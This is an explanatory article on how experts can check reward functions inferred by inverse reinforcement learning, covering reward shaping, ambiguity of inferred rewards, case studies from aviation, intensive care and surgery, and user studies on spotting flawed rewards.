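# Blinded and structured expert review of inferred reward functions

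## What is an inferred reward, and why is it hard to check?

Inverse reinforcement learning methods estimate a person's goals from a record of their behavior. The estimate is a reward function, a rule that gives each situation or action a number, high for what the person seems to want and low for what they seem to avoid. Users of these methods then have to decide whether the rule is right. Often there is no correct reward function to compare it with, so they show it to someone who knows the task and ask whether it looks sensible. Blinded and structured expert review is a group of designs for doing this check more carefully. Most of these designs have only been proposed for use with reward functions, though several have a record in other fields.

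### Rewards, returns and policies

Reward functions come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In chess the reward is easy to state, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Most practical tasks need more complicated rewards. For example, a robot that carries parcels from a depot to a customer's door might lose 1 point for every metre it travels, 2 more for every metre on grass and 8 more for every metre close to a person. All its rewards are negative, so the best trip is the one that loses the fewest points.

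Three routes lead to the door. Route A is 30 m long, with 2 m close to a person, and scores −(30 + 2 × 8) = −46. Route B is 24 m long, with 8 m on grass, and scores −(24 + 8 × 2) = −40. Route C is 38 m long, stays away from people and grass, and scores −38. Route C has the highest score, although it is the longest.

Each trip is a trajectory, meaning one recorded sequence of situations and actions, and its score is its return, the total reward along the way. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020), write the return of a trajectory τ as

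g(τ) = Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

where R is the reward function, sₜ the situation at step t, aₜ the action the agent takes there, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count for less. The robot's scores use γ = 1, so the last metre costs as much as the first. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses its actions. For the robot it covers which way to turn at every corner, including corners that lie on none of the three routes.

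Ordinarily an engineer writes the reward function and a learning algorithm finds a policy with a high return. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the reward from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The approach is appealing because people can often do a task well without being able to say how they weigh its parts. Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. The delivery robot's task has the same difficulty, since it is hard to say whether avoiding a metre beside a pedestrian is worth eight metres of detour. A human courier makes that trade-off many times a day without putting a figure on it, and the courier's trips are easy to record.

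A common approach treats the reward as a weighted sum of features and searches for weights that explain the recorded trips. Here the features are metres travelled, metres on grass and metres close to a person. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes Ng and Russell's version of the search, which starts from a random policy and picks weights under which the expert outscores that policy by as much as possible. It then finds the best policy for those weights, adds it to the policies the expert must outscore, and repeats.

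A reward can also have many more features. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a model of route preferences for Google Maps that was estimated from 110 million trips and improved route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe it is the largest published application. The model has 360 million parameters, far too many for a reviewer to read through. Other users have smaller models but higher stakes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) includes the example of health economists who want to know how physicians trade risk against benefit when they choose a treatment.

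### One behaviour, many rewards

Suppose every courier on record takes route C. Let the penalty for distance be 1 per metre, with an extra penalty of p per metre close to a person and g per metre on grass. Route C beats route A when 38 < 30 + 2p, so p must be above 4. It beats route B when 38 < 24 + 8g, so g must be above 1.75. Any pair of values above those thresholds explains the couriers' choices perfectly. For example, p = 8 and g = 2 works, and so does p = 5 and g = 4, which gives rewards of −40 for route A, −56 for route B and −38 for route C.

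The two rewards lead to different behavior once roadworks close route C. A robot with the first pair of weights then crosses the lawn, while a robot with the second drives past the pedestrian. Gleave and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent has learned its user's first choice correctly but swapped the second and third. The agent behaves faultlessly until the first choice becomes unreachable, and then pursues the worst of the three.

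Recording couriers on more streets would narrow the range for p and g, but some ambiguity would survive any amount of recording. The Gradient points out the extreme case, in which a reward of zero everywhere fits all behaviour because it makes every policy equally good. Less trivial cases arise because behaviour reveals only which actions look better than others in the same situation. As Kang explains, it does not reveal how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from what follows. An analyst can therefore shift reward between earlier and later steps, by a rule set out below, without changing the predicted behaviour. Kang restates a theorem that two rewards lead to the same noisy but otherwise optimal policy exactly when they differ by such a shift. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the reward is also undetermined wherever the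 expert never goes. The algorithm's assumptions determine the value it assigns there.

One remedy is to watch experts who share a reward but work in different environments. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a condition under which observing two such experts is enough to determine the reward, up to an added constant. They also prove that no number of experts is enough when part of the situation changes regardless of what the agent does, as the weather does for an outdoor delivery robot.

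### Two harmless changes

A reviewer may well meet two changes that affect how a reward looks but not which behaviour it favours. The simpler one is scaling. Multiplying the robot's weights by ten, to 10, 20 and 80, also multiplies every score by ten, so route C still scores highest.

The other is potential-based shaping, the rule for shifting reward between steps. It adds a term to the reward for each move from a situation s to a next situation s′:

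R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the potential, Φ, is any function that assigns a number to each situation. The robot gains a situation's potential when it arrives and gives it up when it leaves, so the intermediate potentials cancel when summed along a trajectory. According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), the return of a trajectory from s₀ to s_T changes by γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), regardless of what happens in between.

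Suppose the robot's potential is minus its straight-line distance to the door, and the door is 20 m from the depot. Every trip starts at a potential of −20 and ends at 0, so with γ = 1 every trip gains exactly 20.

| Route | Length | Surcharges | Original score | Weights × 10 | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 m | 2 m close to a person | −46 | −460 | −26 |
| B | 24 m | 8 m on grass | −40 | −400 | −20 |
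| C | 38 m | none | −38 | −380 | −18 |

The shaped reward looks odd on the page because it gives no penalty for moving a metre straight towards the door and a penalty of 2 for moving a metre directly away from it. An expert who believes that every metre should carry the same penalty could reasonably object, but would be mistaken.

The result comes from *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which traced some well-known bugs in shaped rewards to additions that lack this form. Gleave and colleagues state that any other kind of addition changes the best policy for some reward in some environment. Even adding a constant can do so. If the robot's reward drops by one more per metre, routes A and C both fall to −76, and route B, the shortest, becomes the best at −64. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel behaviour,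 points out that constant shifts are safe only when all trips have the same length or the analyst controls for length in some other way.

The two harmless changes are harmless only under certain conditions. Bahrpeyma notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that in tasks that end, the potential at the end must not depend on the agent's actions and is usually set to zero, as it is at the customer's door. Rawat and Rust warn that if shaping replaces the actual next situation s′ with an average over likely ones, the resulting reward matches the original only while the environment keeps working as it did when the analyst took the average.

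Scaling the reward does not change the choices of an agent that always takes the best route. Many inference methods, however, assume a noisier agent that takes each route with probability proportional to the exponential of the route's return divided by a noise scale. With a noise scale of 1 and only these three routes, such a courier would take route C about 88% of the time and route B about 12%. After the tenfold scaling, the courier would take route C almost always, unless the noise scale also grew tenfold.

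### Why an answer key is rare

Researchers who develop inference methods can check their results because they choose the true reward in advance. For language models, *IR³* (2026) treats each of five existing reward models as the true reward and compares the reconstructed reward with it. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1, to compare how the learned and true rewards rank a set of trajectories. Not all studies run such checks, even when the true reward is known. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025) counts the lack of direct validation of the inferred reward as a key limitation of earlier work.

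Outside the laboratory, there is usually no known true reward to compare an inferred reward with. People learn a reward from behaviour when nobody can write the true one down, as Michaud, Gleave and Russell observe in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). Instead, researchers usually train a policy on the inferred reward and watch what it does. Gleave and colleagues show that this test can make a sound reward look bad if the training goes wrong, and a bad reward look sound if its faults don't matter in the test environment.

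Michaud and colleagues found a case of the second failure. They trained a reward function on a simple grid in which an agent should earn 1 for reaching a goal block and 0 otherwise. They fitted the function directly to the true rewards, which should be easier than inferring it from behaviour. When they tested it on handmade scenes, it returned roughly 1 whenever no goal block was visible. In the original grid this rule agrees with the correct one, because an agent that reaches the block covers it. Policies trained on the faulty reward earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the correct one, even after the researchers added a second goal that distorted the function's outputs. Someone who watched only the trained agents would therefore have had no grounds to reject the reward. Yet in a world with an object that destroyed the goals, the same reward would lead the agent straight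 to that object.

Inferring rewards from human behaviour adds further sources of error. Every method must assume how preferences turn into actions, as Skalse and Abate (2023) note in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*. The three standard assumptions all amount to near-optimal choice with some noise, and they found that none is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong model of the environment. The record may also be incomplete. In healthcare, a clinician may have acted on something that never reached the database. Good decisions then look poor and the inferred reward may mislead, according to Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* gives six explanations for a single detour around a toll road: dislike of the toll, a school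 deadline, lack of a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS trace, or congestion caused by other travellers. An unrestricted reward model can fit all six as if they were preferences. Someone who knows the road and its users might be able to tell them apart, which is the main reason to ask an expert.

### What an expert can look at

An expert who looks over an inferred reward judges its face validity, which is whether it looks right to a knowledgeable person. The term comes from psychological testing, where a test has face validity if it appears to measure what it should. A reward can look wrong when it is right, or right when it is wrong. The shaped version of the robot's reward is sound but looks strange. Surcharges of 5 and 4 look plausible, but they send the robot past the pedestrian when route C closes.

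The expert's task depends largely on the form in which the developer presents the reward. If the reward has only a few features, the developer can show the weights, and the expert considers whether 1, 2 and 8 are sensible values. The developer can also provide a cost map, which is a plan of the neighbourhood coloured by the cost the reward assigns to each spot, where cost is reward with the sign reversed. Alternatively, the expert can review a set of trajectories in the order the reward ranks them, here C, B, A, or watch a trained policy drive the robot on its rounds.

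These views reveal different faults. Scaling and shaping change the numbers behind the weights or the map, but not the ranking of the three routes. Replacing 8 and 2 with 5 and 4 changes the weights and swaps A and B in the ranking, but the change is not visible in the trained policy while route C is open.

Whichever view the developer chooses, an informal review has two weaknesses. First, the reviewer knows where the reward came from, and may trust it because a respected colleague wrote it, or distrust it because an algorithm produced it, before reading the weights. A blinded comparison removes that knowledge. Second, nobody knows how often the reviewer would catch an error. An expert's approval of the weights 1, 2 and 8 is useful evidence if the same expert would have rejected 1, 4 and 5, but it is worth very little if the expert approves whatever looks tidy. The organisers can't distinguish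 these cases from a single verdict, so they mix in decoys, which are rewards they already know to be wrong.

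## How are inferred rewards reviewed by experts today?

In most applied studies, the researchers who inferred a reward judge for themselves whether it looks right. They usually read the weights, test how well the reward predicts behaviour, or compare it with another reward. They know where the reward came from, and they rarely have a faulty one to compare it with. A limited search of PubMed and arXiv, using four queries centred on clinicians, found no study that showed inferred rewards to blinded experts, mixed in decoys, or reported how far reviewers of an inferred reward agreed with one another. The search could easily have missed a study from aviation, driving or robotics.

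### Reading the weights

*Quantifying Pilot Operational Deviations Based on Flight Data via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2026) uses recordings of 3,325 landing approaches on the route from Lhasa to Chengdu. It sorts every second of flight into one of 27 situations, according to whether the aircraft's descent, heading and speed were each steady or off in one direction or the other. The "experts" were the fifth of the training flights that spent the most time in the nominal situation, with all three steady. They spent 95.4% of their time there, only slightly more than the 92.6% for the rest.

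The inferred reward gives 1.12 for a steady heading, 1.12 for a steady speed and 0.69 for a steady descent, plus 2.59 when all three hold at once. Chen and colleagues themselves judge that it "correctly" weights heading and speed 1.6 times as heavily as descent. A senior instructor pilot in the study instead reviewed the artificial faulty flights used for testing and confirmed that they resembled real unstable approaches. The team left pilots' evaluation of the system's suggested corrections to future work.

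An instructor might well have questioned the ratio. Descent varied far more than heading or speed in these approaches, and the algorithm penalises a deviation less when it is more common in the expert flights. The lower weight on descent could therefore reflect either what pilots care about or turbulence. Chen and colleagues say their data cannot show whether the variation came from pilots' workload, the air over the plateau, the aircraft's energy, or the width of the band they had chosen for a steady descent.

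Their main evidence for the learned weights is a comparison with a hand-written reward, which gives 10 for steady flight and −200 for extreme deviations. The comparison tested how well each reward separated ordinary flights from 510 artificial faulty ones, measured by AUROC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty flight gets a worse score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The hand-written reward reached 0.685 and the learned reward reached 0.928. The headline figure of 0.941 for the learned reward also includes a second measure, of how far each of the pilot's moves fell short of the best available one.

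Simple measures that used no reward did about as well. The share of time in the nominal situation reached 0.926, and a measure of how many different situations a flight passed through reached 0.936. The hand-written reward was therefore a weak baseline, and beating it is little evidence that 1.6 is the right ratio.

Researchers in medicine interpreted weights this way several years earlier. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, studied when intensive-care doctors take patients off a ventilator and how much sedative they give. Hospital clinicians guided the form of the reward, and an algorithm estimated its seven weights from patient records. The two largest weights were 0.26 for keeping vital signs in a normal range and 0.28 for a term the researchers describe as the cost of each further hour on the ventilator.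 They concluded that doctors prioritize these two things.

The printed formula does not fit that description. It adds the positively weighted ventilator term whenever a patient stays on the machine, which would reward the hours it is supposed to discourage. This may be only a misprint, but a clinician who checked the interpretation against the formula would have had reason to ask about it. Later readers have largely accepted the interpretation. Templin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, cite the study as one that infers clinicians' implicit trade-offs.

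When authors interpret their own reward weights, they show that someone who knows the model can explain the weights sensibly, but this doesn't test whether they would have explained different weights just as sensibly.

### Predicting behaviour and outcomes

The intensive-care study also shows the limits of testing inferred rewards by prediction. Yu and colleagues trained one policy on the inferred weights and others on weights fixed in advance, then counted how often each policy made the same decision as the doctors. The policy trained on the inferred weights, which ranged from 0.02 to 0.28, matched 53.9% of decisions. The policy trained on seven equal weights of about 0.14 matched 53.5%, while those trained on three random sets of weights matched only 14% to 24%. The test ruled out some poor rewards, but it could not distinguish between two that imply quite different things about what doctors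 want.

A close match with doctors' behaviour also doesn't show that the behaviour was good. The inferred policy agreed with the doctors' sedative doses 44.5% of the time in admissions that the researchers classed as expert care, but 63.4% of the time in admissions where doctors had to intubate the patient more than once.

A program can predict people's actions without using a reward. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) reanalysed public recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people driving on a simulated highway. Their method infers a reward while allowing for people who look only a few steps ahead, and the number of steps can vary with the situation. It predicted 64.7% of actions in the crossing task and 71.8% in the driving task, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method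 that assumes unlimited foresight. A program that copied people's actions without using a reward predicted 68.9% and 79.4%.

Medical researchers sometimes look at patients' outcomes as well. In *Smart Imitator*, Perera, Liu and colleagues (2025) inferred rewards for treating sepsis and diabetes. Before the inference, clinical experts helped to write rules for spotting poor treatment steps. One rule for sepsis flags a step after which organ failure and blood lactate have both worsened and blood pressure is outside a narrow range. The researchers then used the inferred reward to train a treatment policy and estimated from past records that sepsis mortality under it would be 11.9%, compared with 14.8% for the best competing method. This estimate reflects the whole system, including the experts' rules and the policy's training, so the other parts could mask a fault in the reward.

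Robotics researchers can often measure success directly. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) reports how often agents trained on the inferred reward finish a maze and how many kitchen subtasks they complete. For two harder manipulation tasks, it tests whether the reward separates good trajectories from poor ones. *GRACE* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the inferred reward as program code. A reviewer could in principle read this code line by line, but the reported checks compare the inferred reward with the true reward, which the researchers knew. The checks also showed that some accurate rewards gave too little guidance along the way, so an agent sometimes failed to learn the task from them.

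All these tests assess a reward by behaviour under the conditions tested. They can therefore miss differences between rewards that appear only under other conditions, just as the courier records could not distinguish between two pairs of surcharges while route C was open.

### Agreement with another reward

When the true rewards are unknown, a researcher can still check whether a second method gives the same answer. For each participant, Kim and colleagues correlated the rewards that their method and the standard one assigned to every available action. The average correlation was about 0.75 for the crossing task and 0.86 for the driving task. Repeated runs of a single method correlated at 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for driving, so changing the method added little disagreement beyond that caused by chance variation in training.

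This is good evidence that the result does not depend on one particular algorithm. But the two methods learn from the same recordings, and both train a reward to distinguish people's behaviour from an agent's imitation of it. An error from the data or this shared approach would appear in both.

In a more demanding comparison, Chen and colleagues changed the definition of an expert, selecting flights for physical smoothness instead of time in the nominal situation. Only 6.2% of flights qualified under both definitions, yet the two inferred rewards ranked the 27 situations in nearly the same order, with a Kendall correlation of 0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ranking is therefore unlikely to depend on their definition of an expert, though both sets of flights came from the same route and passed through the same 27 situations.

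Measures of agreement can also fall after a harmless change to the reward function. Chen and colleagues report that potential-based shaping altered the best policy in their model, which would contradict the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell. Their evidence is a Kendall correlation below 0.85 between the shaped and unshaped versions. Elsewhere in the study, this statistic compares the rewards of individual situations, and shaping can reorder those without changing which action is best. If the statistic also compares those rewards here, the theorem would lead one to expect the low figure.

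In *Fundamentals of Arthroscopic Surgery Training and beyond*, Ovinnikov, Beuret and colleagues (2024) checked a learned reward against a hand-written one by using both to score two expert practitioners and three novices on a simulator for keyhole joint surgery. Both rewards ranked the five people in the same order, with the two experts on top, as did the simulator's usual measure, the length of the recording. The two rewards also gave nearly identical scores, at 0.732 and 0.742 for the best performer. However, the learned reward for this task appears to come from demonstrations by a virtual agent that the team had trained on the hand-written reward, which would make a close match likely.

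The same team also scored 100 recordings of a simulated abdominal examination. In those recordings, the learned reward correlated strongly with the distance the camera travelled (0.73 to 0.82, ignoring sign) and weakly with a safety measure based on the camera's distance from the anatomy (0.25). A surgeon would have to judge whether economy of movement should count for so much more than safety.

### Asking an outside expert

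Ovinnikov and colleagues call the validation of learned rewards an open question and suggest that an independent expert could check the scores using a standardised protocol. The two protocols they cite are forms for rating a surgeon's skill. An expert using them would judge the performance, which would test the reward only indirectly, through its agreement with those ratings.

The closest thing to a structured review found in the search was of a hand-written reward. *Automatic therapy planning based on concept drift* (Ramírez-Cruz, Sucar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that chooses exercise games for people recovering from a stroke. Its reward adds 50 for an improving trend in movement and 20 for a high success rate, and subtracts 150 when a patient is failing at high difficulty. One physiotherapist examined the whole design, including the reward, and then worked through 72 cases,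 half of them real sessions recorded with three healthy volunteers and half partly synthetic.

In each case the physiotherapist chose one of four actions, such as moving to a harder type of game or going back to an easier one, before seeing the system's recommendation. The researchers then revealed the recommendation and asked whether the physiotherapist agreed with it, and in 63 of the 72 cases the physiotherapist did. Choosing first prevented the recommendation from influencing the initial choice, but it could still have influenced whether the physiotherapist agreed.

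The paper acknowledges that the reviewer was not independent, having helped to set the priorities in the reward. With only one reviewer, the study also could not measure agreement between reviewers. Approval of the recommendations is weak evidence that the individual numbers in the reward were right. The policy hardly changed when the researchers varied the penalty of 150, so a physiotherapist who saw only the recommendations could hardly have told a good value from a bad one.

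| Study | Who judged the reward | What they saw | Knew its source? | Compared with | Agreement between reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | The three authors | Weights and test scores | Yes | Hand-written reward, simple counts | None reported |
| Yu and colleagues | The three authors | Seven weights | Yes | Equal and random weights | None reported |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | The four authors | Scores for recorded performances | Yes | Hand-written reward, recording length | None reported |
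| Kim and colleagues | The five authors | Correlations and action preferences | Yes | Reward from a second method | Between methods only |
| Ramírez-Cruz and colleagues (hand-written reward) | One physiotherapist | The reward, then 72 cases | Yes, but chose before seeing each recommendation | The physiotherapist's own choices | Not applicable |

Blinded ratings with agreement statistics are already used for other kinds of AI output. In *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, for example, raters scored therapy exercises without knowing that AI had written some of them. For inferred rewards, how reliably experts tell sound ones from faulty ones has not been measured. *IR³* comes close for language models. It uses responses known to exploit a reward to find the features responsible, with a precision above 90%. But that figure is for an automatic detector, and a person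 reading the same features might do better or worse.

Yu and colleagues already had much of what they needed for a small test with the clinicians who had advised on the form of the reward. They had five sets of weights, three of which reproduced doctors' decisions badly. Showing the clinicians all five sets without labels would have given a first indication of whether they could pick out the poor ones and whether they preferred the inferred weights to seven equal weights.

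## Can experts spot a flawed reward function by reading it?

The closest evidence comes from three experiments with people who know reinforcement learning. Participants wrote rewards in one, chose between two finished rewards in another, and tuned a reward's weights in the third. All the rewards were hand-written, and the tasks were simulations with a known goal, so the researchers could check the results. Participants needed no specialist knowledge of the task beyond its rules. The experiments therefore test only whether people can work out from a set of numbers what an agent would do, which is one part of a reviewer's job.

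### A reward made of four numbers

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, gave 30 practitioners a small task called Hungry-Thirsty. An agent spends 200 steps on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls in between. At each step it can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry whenever it did not eat on the previous step, and it can eat only at the food and only when it is not thirsty. Thirst returns with 10% probability at each step, and only drinking at the water ends it. The goal is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, so a good agent drinks, walks to the food, eats until it is thirsty and walks back to the water.

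The reward depends only on whether the agent is hungry and whether it is thirsty, so it consists of four numbers. The plain version simply gives 1 for every step without hunger. Participants could write whatever they liked, and two of them, labelled P25 and P23 in the study, submitted these rewards:

| Situation | Plain reward | P25's reward | P23's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1 | −0.05 |
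| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 0.5 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Booth and colleagues report that the best policy for P25's reward function is to stay at the water and drink forever, even though the numbers look reasonable. The best situation has the highest number and the worst has the lowest. Being hungry but not thirsty earns a small reward, which makes sense because the agent has to drink before it can eat.

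Adding up the rewards shows why. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on the four-by-four grid. On a good trip, the agent walks nine steps without becoming thirsty and earns 9 × 0.3 = 2.7. It then eats for ten steps, the average time before thirst returns, and earns 9 × 1 − 0.35 = 8.65. The nine steps back, hungry and thirsty, earn −9. The whole trip takes 28 steps and earns 2.35, whereas drinking for 28 steps earns 8.4. Most trips go worse than this, because the agent has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of reaching the food before becoming thirsty.

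The fault in P23's reward is harder to see because it depends on the layout. With the food three steps away, a good trip takes 16 steps and earns 10.85, against 8 for drinking. With the food nine steps away, a good trip takes 28 steps and earns 13.55, against 14 for drinking. This fits Booth and colleagues' finding that the reward works when food and water are in adjacent corners and fails when they are in opposite ones. To find that fault, a reader would need to know the distances as well as the four numbers, and do the sum.

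### What thirty practitioners wrote

Most participants were doctoral students, and the rest were advanced undergraduates, master's students and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had about an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings. They could train agents and see the results before submitting, so they had much more information than the reward values alone. They also had a reason to try, because the designers of the ten best agents would get a $10 bonus.

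Booth and colleagues then computed the best policy for each submitted reward and compared its performance with that of the best policy for the plain reward. They counted a reward as encoding the task only if the two policies performed equally well in every layout. With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. In opposite corners only 14 did, so 16 participants (53%) had submitted a reward that failed to encode the task. The grid size may have made a difference. Eight of the first 12 participants failed on a six-by-six grid. After watching them struggle, the researchers switched to the smaller grid, where eight of 18 failed.

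Almost all participants (97%) wrote a more elaborate reward function than the plain one, although the plain one would have passed and every available learning algorithm could learn from it.

Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, which happens when a reward suits one learning algorithm or group of settings but does worse than some other reward across a wider range. They examined the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), a reward they had abandoned clearly beat their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. "Clearly" meant an average of four more steps without hunger per 200-step episode.

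A reader could see little of this overfitting in P20's case. P20 tried a reward of −0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and 1, in the order of the table, and then submitted −5, 15, 5 and 100. Dividing the submitted reward by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged and gives −0.05, 0.15, 0.05 and 1, each within 0.15 of the abandoned value. Yet with one of the algorithms, agents averaged about 28 steps without hunger per episode on the abandoned reward and 0.2 on the submitted one. Overfitting is a mismatch between a reward and a learning algorithm, so an expert who knows only the task has little chance of finding it by reading, and it would be unfair to count missing it as a reviewer's mistake.

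### Judging situations one at a time

The participants talked aloud as they worked, and 83% of them said, in some form, that one situation was better than another and should therefore get a higher number. P25 gave the highest reward to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest to being both, and decided that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. This is a defensible ranking of single moments, but an agent maximises total reward, so a small reward that it can collect on every step may be worth more than a large one that takes many steps to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned how rewards accumulate.

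Booth and colleagues consider this habit the main cause of the invalid rewards. They note that Knox and Stone described it in 2015 among non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback. The evidence that the habit caused the failures is only suggestive, because it comes from the researchers' reading of the transcripts. If 25 of the 30 people judged situations one at a time and 14 wrote valid rewards, at least nine wrote valid rewards despite the habit.

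Knowing about the problem was not always enough to avoid it. P23 explained that rewarding the agent for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, since it would collect reward at the water instead of looking for food, but then submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state.

A reviewer with the same habit could approve a flawed reward like P25's, or reject a sound one because its numbers seem to be in the wrong order. Singh, Lewis and Barto, who introduced the task in 2009, searched for the reward that worked best in a version without a time limit. Booth and colleagues report that the best reward was −0.05, −0.01, 1 and 0.5, which gives the agent twice as much for being thirsty but not hungry as for being neither. Anyone who ranks the four situations by how pleasant they are would object to that order.

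A reviewer could make the same mistake with the delivery robot's weights. A courier who sees a surcharge of 2 per metre of grass might consider whether grass is a quarter as bad as passing close to a person. A surcharge of 1.5 would probably look just as sensible, but it would change route B's score from −40 to −36. Route C would still score −38, so the robot would switch to route B and drive across the lawn every day.

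### Scoring a reward against a ranking

A program can do these sums for the reviewer. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient for this purpose. Someone who knows the task ranks a set of trajectories from best to worst, the program ranks the same trajectories by their returns, and the coefficient measures how well the two rankings agree:

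σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs of trajectories that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only for the person. Without ties, the coefficient is the share of pairs on which the two rankings agree minus the share on which they disagree. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

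Muslimani and colleagues give the example of a car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has 0 and a crash has −50. The fourth option, risky driving, ends in a safe trip 90% of the time and a crash 10% of the time, so its average return is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. The reward therefore ranks risky driving above staying parked, though most people would rather stay parked. A person with that preference orders five of the six possible pairs of options the same way as the reward and one the opposite way, so the coefficient is (5 − 1) / √(6 × 6) = 0.67.

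That score may look fairly good for a reward that prefers a one-in-ten chance of a crash to staying parked, because the coefficient counts every reversed pair equally, however serious the consequences. If someone ranks the routes C, B, A, the delivery robot's surcharges of 5 and 4 would score 0.33, because they reverse one of the three pairs. The original surcharges of 8 and 2 would score 1.

One advantage of the coefficient over reading the weights is that harmless changes don't affect it. For potential-based shaping, though, Muslimani and colleagues prove that this is guaranteed only if the trajectories in each pair start in the same situation, or in the same mix of situations. With the robot's distance-based potential, shaping adds 20 to a trip from a depot 20 m from the door and 30 to a trip from one 30 m away, so it could change the order of trips from different depots. A reward of zero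 everywhere, which is consistent with any behaviour, gets no score, because it ties every pair and the formula divides by zero if the person has ranked them without ties.

Someone still has to rank the trajectories. Muslimani and colleagues tested how many are needed in Hungry-Thirsty by scoring 54 rewards with sets of different sizes. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with scores from 1,200, and using 25 trajectories raised this to 0.93. More complicated tasks might well need more. When the true reward is known, a program can also rank them, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* uses 500 trajectories per task.

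### Choosing between two rewards

Muslimani and colleagues then tested whether the coefficient helps people judge rewards. Eleven practitioners with research experience in reinforcement learning studied 12 recordings of agents in Hungry-Thirsty, along with a ranking presented as a domain expert's. They then saw pairs of rewards and chose the one that better matched the expert's preferences. Each participant made four choices in each of three conditions. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen reward did better at the actual task than agents trained on the other, both during training and at the end.

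| What participants saw | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two rewards | 65% | 3.19 |
| The rewards and their coefficients | 93% | 1.96 |
| The rewards, their coefficients and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Guessing would give 50%. Six of the 11 participants (55%) did no better than that from the rewards alone, while three made no mistakes. These individual results are weak evidence, since with four choices each, 69% of people tossing a coin would also get no more than half right. The improvement with the coefficient was statistically significant. The six weakest participants spent longer on the choices without the coefficient but still did worse on them.

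The unaided condition was called "Reward Only", but its participants could also return to the ranked recordings whenever they liked, so in principle they could have worked out the coefficient by hand. One participant said that going through all the trajectories on paper would be very hard and slow.

The coefficient also succeeded here partly because of how the recordings were ranked. The researchers ranked them without a domain expert, using the number of steps without hunger, which is the true measure of the task. The coefficients that participants saw were therefore based on the right answer. Outside the laboratory, a person would provide the ranking, and Muslimani and colleagues warn that the coefficient could mislead if the ranking does not reflect what that person wants.

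The test was narrow. In all 12 pairs listed in the study's appendix, the better reward function assigns the lower value to being hungry but not thirsty. In one pair, only that value differs. Agents averaged 31.6 steps without hunger when that value was 0 and 1.2 steps when it was 1.5, with the other three values fixed at −5, 3.25 and 5. Someone who always chose the function with the lower value for that state would have made every choice correctly. The 65% therefore measures how often practitioners avoided one particular mistake, the one P25 made, and they might do better or worse with a different kind of flaw.

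The better of two reward functions can still be incorrect. Another pair consisted of (−5, 0, −2.5, 5) and (−5, 1.5, 3.25, 5). Agents averaged 29.7 steps without hunger on the first and 1.2 on the second, so the first was the right choice. But when the food is nine steps from the water, an agent that stays at the water earns 0 under the first reward, while even a trip that goes well earns 9 × 5 − 2.5 − 9 × 5 = −2.5. Under both rewards, the best policy in that layout is never to eat. A careful reviewer would have rejected both, but the study did not offer that option.

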